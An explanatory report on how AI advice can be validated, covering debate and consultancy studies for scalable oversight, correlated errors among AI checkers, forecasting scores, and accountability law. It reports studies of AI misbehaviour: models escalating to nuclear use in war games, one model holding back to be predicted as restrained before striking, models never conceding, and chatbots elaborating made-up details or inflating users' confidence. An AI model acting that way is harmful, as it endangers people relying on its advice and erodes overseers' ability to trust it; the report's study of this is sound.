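In the first experiments on debate, by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate. Debate beat consultancy in Michael and colleagues' 2023 study, in which the judges could not read the stories they were asked about. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. But when Kenton and colleagues let judges see everything the debaters could, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly.

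The benefit in the 2023 study may therefore have come largely from quotations that showed the judge parts of the hidden text. Such quotations would help less in a law office, where the lawyer usually has access to the whole file but lacks the time or expertise to check it.

Recchia and colleagues tested people on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 participants each answered four two-option questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and could then change their answers. They knew that GPT-3.5 was usually right, and its initial answer was right for three of each participant's four questions. Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have reached 75 percent by always accepting GPT-3.5's initial answer.

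Half of the participants first read GPT-3.5's arguments for both options, much like a one-round debate. Reading them did not significantly improve overall accuracy. It did help when GPT-3.5 was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

The second study gave people more time. 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 had answered 75 percent of the questions correctly. About half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written for checking its answer. Freelancers with the list were right 73 percent of the time, and those without it were right 74 percent of the time. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggested points would help.

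Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73 percent. Two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that seeing an answer first can make research less useful, because people look for evidence that supports it. The models are old and the participants were not professionals, so lawyers or doctors using current systems might do better.

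A larger study in 2026 was more favorable to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recruited 507 people across five experiments on science and technology topics, selected so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate and fell slightly, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, after a consultancy.

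Debate helped people overcome false beliefs, but accuracy of 57.6 percent is not much better than guessing between two options. The groups also appear, from the percentages, to have had only about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Judgments made with at least 85 percent confidence were right 75 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of judgments were that confident.

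Reading debates did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Both were more accurate before reading any debate than people were afterwards, partly because the researchers had not given these AI judges false beliefs.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes closest to medicine because it tested debates about COVID-19. Human judges reached 70.1 percent accuracy, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent. Public controversies like these are easier to follow than a dispute between two diagnoses.

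These results may not hold as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate worked best but every method failed more often as the supervised system became stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to a simple point that a weak judge can check, so that persuasive skill matters less.

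### When checkers make the same mistakes

If two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors, 1 percent of errors will get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 5 percent will when the second checker misses half of the errors the first one missed.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

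*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If a person and an AI checker each miss 10 percent of errors, the proportion they both miss is 0.01 + 0.09*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their misses. A joint miss rate of 5 percent therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

Using checkers from different developers may reduce the errors they share, but choosing a more accurate checker may matter more. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models that judged whether claims were true, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors, that would reduce the share both miss from about 4.2 to 3.3 percent. In the experiment, the share of false claims that both models accepted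 fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

Better models may share more mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Gorbett and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found more correlation among more capable models. A hospital that replaces both its diagnostic system and its checker with better ones should make fewer errors overall, but the checker may catch a smaller share of them.

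Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings.

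Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. A law firm could therefore use the models to flag disagreements instead of having them vote. If a lawyer researched every question on which any two models disagreed, the only errors left unchecked would be those where all 15 gave the same wrong answer, which could be at most 1.6 percent of the questions. The lawyer might have to research a large share of the questions, and would still need to work out which model was right.

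A second AI opinion also adds little to forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast look wrong, but this is also true of human forecasts.

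Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A user asks two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In tests of the models' written answers, the method exposed 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors. It can't expose an error when both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

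Checkers are likely to be more independent when they use different information, such as a newer case database or findings from a physical examination of the patient, than when they use different software.

### Where automatic checks work and who uses them

Automatic checks work best when a program can compare the output with a fixed record or recalculate it. A program can look up a citation, search a court opinion for a quotation, compare a prescription with a list of known drug interactions, or add up a column of figures. Hospitals were using drug-interaction software long before LLMs, although doctors dismiss many of its alerts.

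Asking a chatbot to look over the same material is less reliable. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, planted errors in five sets of chemistry results and asked the free version of ChatGPT to evaluate them. It identified the errors in three sets, and found those in the other two after the user said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. In one of those two, it identified the units as wrong but did not correct the calculation properly. It also raised speculative concerns about a set of results with no errors. The test had only six conversations, but Lavinda cites a much larger one in which six models repeated or elaborated on a made-up detail in a patient's case in 50 to 83 percent of their answers.

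Omissions remain the main weakness, because finding one still requires redoing the research. Liu and colleagues tested five types of error, all of them mistakes in what the text says, so their results do not show whether an AI checker would notice a missing precedent.

A correct conclusion can also hide mistakes in the steps leading to it. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), AI systems worked through medical cases step by step. AI graders found a potentially unsafe decision in most of the cases that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, though they disagreed about how serious the harm would be. When the systems fixed an error after being corrected, they often introduced something else potentially unsafe.

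There is little public evidence that courts rely on automatic citation checks. *Courts ordered to police AI without a budget* (Slomanson, 2026) describes California judges under pressure to verify authorities themselves with limited resources. An article in the National Law Review proposes that courts require a link to an authoritative source for every citation. That would expose most invented cases at filing, but a link to a real case doesn't show that the case supports the argument.

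*Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) describes a federal judge in Texas who has an AI tool prepare a timeline of each case, which he then reviews. This saves his clerks up to an hour, and he can compare each date with the filings.

AI developers rely on AI checkers much more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI writes at least 75 percent of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that Anthropic uses automatic reviews, with people stepping in mainly for exceptions. It quotes a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher saying that staff have little choice but to have another copy of a model read the first one's output. Two copies of the same model are especially likely to make the same mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading lab using debate or a similar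 oversight method in production.

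## Whether strategic advice can be validated at all

A checker, whether a person or another AI system, needs something to compare the advice with, and strategic recommendations offer less of this than legal arguments or medical diagnoses. Suppose an AI system advises the directors of a supermarket chain to expand into a neighboring country. They will make this decision only once, and profits could take five years to appear. As with any market entry, the directors can check the facts behind the plan, but they will never see how the chain would have done if it had stayed at home.

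Local competitors may cut their prices in response to the newcomer, so the market may have changed by the time the first store opens. Strategists need no license, so no exam sets a minimum standard for the adviser. The owners may also disagree about the goal. For example, the founding family may want a business to leave to its children, while an investment fund wants to sell its shares in three years.

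The directors would learn little even from a clear result. Suppose good plans of this kind succeed 60 percent of the time and bad ones 40 percent, and the directors think this plan is equally likely to be good or bad. If it succeeds after five years, they should raise their estimate that it was a good plan only from 50 to 60 percent.

### How to score a forecast

Most strategic advice depends on forecasts, which are easier to check than plans. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from political and economic experts and checking which came true. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts were barely more accurate than random guessing. Tetlock later described a small group who did much better, and called them *superforecasters*.

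The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score for that question is

(*p* − *o*)².

A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always answered 50 percent would score 0.25.

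Scores are useful mainly for comparing forecasters on the same questions, because some questions are much easier than others. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

### AI's forecasting record in 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) noted that they held five of the top ten places a few weeks before the contest ended. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete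 with the best human forecasters.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. A year earlier, they had led by about 20. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94 percent of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. However, four of the ten professionals each scored higher than every bot.

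AI systems had probably matched superforecasters by July on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The benchmark's accuracy index gives 100 to a perfect forecaster and 50 to one who always answers 50 percent. Harford reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. A forecaster would also score 68.9 by assigning a probability of 68.9 percent to each of a series of events that all happened, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097. Even the best forecasters are therefore far from certain about most questions.

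The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. On some questions, forecasters also receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether any of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters had beaten those prices. None had, after a correction for the number tested, and 442 did worse than if they had copied the price. This matters for strategy because no market sets a price on whether a supermarket chain's foreign stores will make a profit.

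### Forty-four years of decisions

A company could score its own advisers instead, but it would need a very long record. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench and GPT-4.5 had 0.101. A company choosing between two advisers might reasonably want to detect a difference of that size, 0.02.

Both advisers forecast the same questions, and the company calculates the difference between their scores on each one. Let *d* be the true average difference and *s* the standard deviation, which measures how much the difference varies between questions. The number of questions the company needs is about

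*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s* / *d*)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference where none exists to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the company an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (80 percent *power*). If *s* is 0.15, then *n* is (2.8 × 7.5)², or 441. A board that makes ten strategic decisions a year, with one forecast for each, would need 44 years, and by then neither adviser would exist in anything like its present form.

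A record of forecasts can expose a poor adviser in a reasonable time, but it can't rank two good ones. If the true difference were 0.06 instead of 0.02, the company would need only 49 questions, or about five years of decisions.

Some business forecasts can be checked much sooner. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) compared quarterly earnings forecasts from a startup called Samaya with Wall Street's estimates. Samaya's were better 40 times out of 50. Large American companies report profits above analysts' estimates roughly three quarters of the time, so a rule that always added a little to the estimate might have won about 37 times. That rule is a better comparison than a coin flip, which would almost never win 40 times, and the test would be more convincing if Samaya had also beaten it.

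### Why a good forecaster can give bad advice

An adviser with an excellent Brier score (a measure of forecast accuracy) can still recommend the wrong plan, because forecasts compare only the options somebody has proposed. If a retail chain asks whether to open 20 or 50 foreign stores, accurate forecasts for both will not reveal that buying a local competitor would be better.

A second difficulty is that a board choosing a plan needs *conditional forecasts*, which estimate what will happen if it takes a particular action. Most questions on Metaculus are instead about what will happen, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought that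 AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and a new test is under way.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead, because companies that take an action may differ from those that don't. The table gives invented figures for how often a company's sales grow over a year.

| | With a price cut | Without a price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Weak market | 30% | 20% |
| Strong market | 80% | 70% |

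Suppose a price cut raises the chance that sales grow from 20 to 30 percent in a weak market and from 70 to 80 percent in a strong one. Companies mostly cut prices when business is bad. If 90 percent of the cuts happen in weak markets, sales grow after 35 percent of cuts. If 90 percent of the companies that leave prices alone are in strong markets, sales grow for 65 percent of them. An adviser who knows only these averages will forecast a 35 percent chance of growth with a cut and a 65 percent chance without one. Both forecasts are accurate and would score well, but a board that acted on them would leave prices alone and lose sales.

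The adviser could avoid this mistake by asking which market the company is in. The general remedy is to include every circumstance that affects both the decision and the result. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI system. Alexander says at least one company already tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method still depends on someone knowing which circumstances matter.

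Researchers can directly test forecasts of a decision's effects only where they can replay events. The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which a player can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. An AI system that predicts the effect of that change well has at least shown that it can tell causes from coincidences. However, that skill may not carry over to a foreign grocery market, which lacks a game's fixed rules.

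Finally, a forecast does not provide all the benefits of planning. Harford argues that a scenario exercise is valuable partly because it brings experts and decision-makers together to think through an uncertain future. Managers who receive only a probability may not know what to do when events depart from the plan.

### Asking investors to judge the plan

Another substitute for the truth is the opinion of experienced judges. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, took ten business plans submitted to a European startup accelerator, five accepted and five rejected. They gave GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan. They corrected the spelling and grammar in the originals so poor writing would not count against the entrepreneurs. 250 people with investment experience rated one version of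 each plan without knowing who had written it.

The raters recommended accepting 57 percent of the entrepreneurs' plans and about 62 percent of the AI's. The AI's advantage was mainly over plans that the accelerator had rejected. Its plans did about as well as the accepted ones. The experiment used only ten business ideas, so another ten might give a different result, and the raters had none of their own money at stake. It shows that an old model could write plans that investors like, but nobody built the businesses to test whether the investors were right.

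The correlation of 0.52 between an LLM's ratings and investors' ratings, mentioned earlier, comes from the same paper, which used GPT-3.5 and 138 plans from a startup competition. Agreement between individual judges was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If their disagreements were random, the average scores of two separate panels of four judges would correlate at about 0.57. GPT-3.5 therefore predicted a panel's opinion almost as well as a second panel would have. A judge's verdict is hard to treat as the reference standard for strategy when another judge would often have given a different one.

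### Measuring what happens to the business

Real outcomes are better evidence. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde used them in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, in which AI models and people predicted how much money 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise. The projects were still collecting money, so the final totals did not exist yet. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final result, while the human evaluators' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. The test is convincing evidence of an ability to pick winners among other people's projects, but that is closer to an investor's job than to a chief executive's.

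A randomized trial can test the advice itself. In a 2023 study, Otis and colleagues gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either a GPT-4-based AI mentor on WhatsApp or an ordinary business guide. On average, the mentor made no difference to revenue and profit. Owners who had been doing well gained around 15 percent, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse, apparently because they had asked about harder problems.

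The control group showed what would have happened without the advice, which a single company can never observe. Researchers can therefore validate a strategic adviser, at least on average and for many small, similar businesses. A supermarket chain about to expand abroad can learn less from such a trial, because no researcher can recruit 640 similar chains in the same position.

Executives' forecasts may also suffer when they consult AI. In an experiment described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, more than 300 managers and executives predicted Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, and others consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were worse than those of the people who had talked to colleagues. All the forecasts concerned one share price, so the results depend heavily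 on how that price happened to move. The ChatGPT users' increased confidence fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 answered consultants' doubts with more persuasion.

Even a successful trial may not predict what happens once everyone uses the same AI adviser and receives the same plan. If one of a town's ten bakeries follows an AI's advice to sell expensive sourdough, it may do very well, and a trial would record a success. If all ten do the same, they will split a small number of customers. The adviser's value therefore depends partly on how many competitors use it, which a trial with only a few users in each market cannot measure.

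### Simulated wars

Governments can't run randomized trials of wars, so researchers use simulations. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which a language model played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored the actions by severity, with −2 for de-escalation and 60 for nuclear use.

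All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, even when the simulation began without a conflict. The four models trained to behave safely rarely used nuclear weapons, and two of them, GPT-4 and Claude 2, never did. In a version of GPT-4 without that training, about 7 percent of actions were nuclear. These models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept whose results may depend on how they worded the instructions.

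*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation in a war game taken from an earlier study. A simulation therefore tests a model together with its instructions, so an army that changes the instructions would have to test again.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a newer set of games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear-armed powers through 21 crises. Each turn, both sides first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action before seeing what the other side had done. The action did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

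Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for the battlefield) in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation represented accidents by sometimes replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

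GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario had a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no time limit, mostly by holding back while the opponent escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in every game. Its earlier restraint had led opponents to predict more of the same, and twice Gemini predicted a less extreme move just before GPT-5.2's nuclear attack ended the game. The sample is small, and Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. But a tester who had tried GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have concluded that it was a cautious adviser.

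A model's score in such a game is a poor measure of how good its advice is. Claude won the most games, eight of 12 against the other models, and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 64 percent of all its games. A defense ministry that chose its adviser by win rate would choose Claude, although hardly any government would want advice that so often leads to nuclear threats. The opponents were also language models, so the win rate does not show how well the same tactics would work against people. According to Payne, an earlier comparison with national security experts found that language models were significantly more aggressive.

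Simulations are still useful for ruling out advisers. If a model never considers a concession in 21 crises, a ministry has good reason not to ask it whether to make one. A model that behaves sensibly in all 21 has passed a minimum test, but nobody can check whether the simulation is realistic, because there is no set of real nuclear crises to compare it with.

### Who answers for strategy now

In company law, courts deal with this problem by examining how directors decided instead of whether they were right. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, courts generally do not second-guess a business decision if the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. This *business judgment rule* protects directors even if the decision is a disaster.

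Directors can be liable for a poor process even if the result looks good. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's highest court held that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent. They had approved the company's sale at well above the market price, but did so after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute presentation, without seeing the written agreement.

Directors may also rely on experts. Delaware's statute protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees, or another person whom they reasonably believe to be competent in the matter and whom the company chose with reasonable care. An AI system may not count as a "person", so directors would be safer relying on a finance director or consultant who has used the system and stands behind its conclusions. To show reasonable care in choosing that expert, they might have to ask how the expert checked the output. Australian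 law is stricter, since it presumes that a director's reliance was reasonable only if the director also independently assessed the advice.

Military commanders can delegate tasks but remain responsible for what their command does. A tribunal can try a commander for war crimes, including some that subordinates committed. A lawful but bad plan more often leads to the commander's removal. Governments that have promised human control over nuclear weapons have likewise settled that a human will decide, but not how to judge the advice that person receives.

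Consultants usually promise reasonable skill and care, not a good result, and their contracts often cap their liability at a multiple of the fee. A client who follows their recommendation and loses money will therefore rarely recover much of it.

The best-known refund for AI-assisted consulting was over false references, not bad strategy. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that do not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a generative AI model, but the firm did not say that AI had caused the errors. It agreed to refund the last installment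 of its fee.

The department said the recommendations had not changed. That may be reasonable if they rested on Deloitte's own examination of the system, but it also shows the limits of using a refund to hold Deloitte accountable. An outside academic could prove a reference was false by searching for it, but nobody could have shown in the same way that a recommendation was wrong. Deloitte would probably have kept the whole fee even if a recommendation had been wrong.

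### Predictions, red teams, stages and trials

Companies and governments can still collect better evidence than they usually do. The cheapest method is to write down predictions before a decision, with probabilities and dates. The supermarket chain could ask its AI adviser for ten forecasts instead of one about whether the expansion will succeed. These could cover things such as rents, the first store's sales, staff turnover and whether the largest competitor will cut its prices within six months.

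With ten forecasts for each of ten decisions a year, the company would need about four and a half years instead of 44 if the forecasts were independent. They are not, because a recession would upset most of them at once. If the score differences for forecasts about the same decision have a correlation of 0.3, ten of them provide only as much information as about 2.7 independent ones, by the formula given earlier for AI judges. The company would then need about 16 years to detect the difference of 0.02, but less than two to detect one of 0.06.

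A company could also test the AI adviser on other companies' past decisions, as long as those decisions were made after the model's training data ended. Otherwise the model may repeat outcomes recorded in its training data.

A *red team* is a group that attacks a plan before anyone carries it out. AI makes this much cheaper. Csaszar and colleagues described to GPT-4 a business school's plan for spending a billion-dollar gift, and it produced 15 objections. They note that fear of contradicting the chief executive doesn't hold a model back. But a model can produce 15 objections to any plan, good or bad. Before relying on an AI red team, a company could give it several old plans, half of them with planted faults such as an outdated tariff or a market counted twice, and check whether it raises its most serious objections to the faulty ones. That would measure how well it finds factual mistakes,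 but not how well it judges a whole plan.

Committing money in stages limits the damage from bad advice even if nobody recognizes beforehand that the advice is bad. Suppose the chain would gain $60 million if the expansion succeeds and lose $50 million if it fails, and the AI estimates a 60 percent chance of success. The expected gain is $16 million. If the true chance is only 20 percent, the expected loss is $28 million.

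The chain could instead open a few trial stores first, for $2 million, and go ahead only if they do well. If the trial gives the correct result 80 percent of the time, the expected gain is $22.8 million when the AI's estimate is right. When the true chance of success is 20 percent, the expected loss is only $0.4 million. The trial doesn't show whether the AI is a good adviser, but it makes the answer matter far less. It works best if the directors decide in advance what sales figure would make them stop, because after a disappointing year they will be tempted to find excuses to continue. The drawback is that competitors also see the trial stores and have a year to prepare.

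The strongest evidence comes from trials that a company can reverse and repeat. A chain with 200 stores could adopt an AI's pricing advice in 100 of them, chosen at random, and compare their profits with those of the other 100 after three months. If the advice was bad, the chain could restore the old prices. After a few dozen trials like this, it would know a good deal about how far to trust the system on pricing, but much less about whether to trust it on a merger, which the chain can't try in half its stores or undo after three months.
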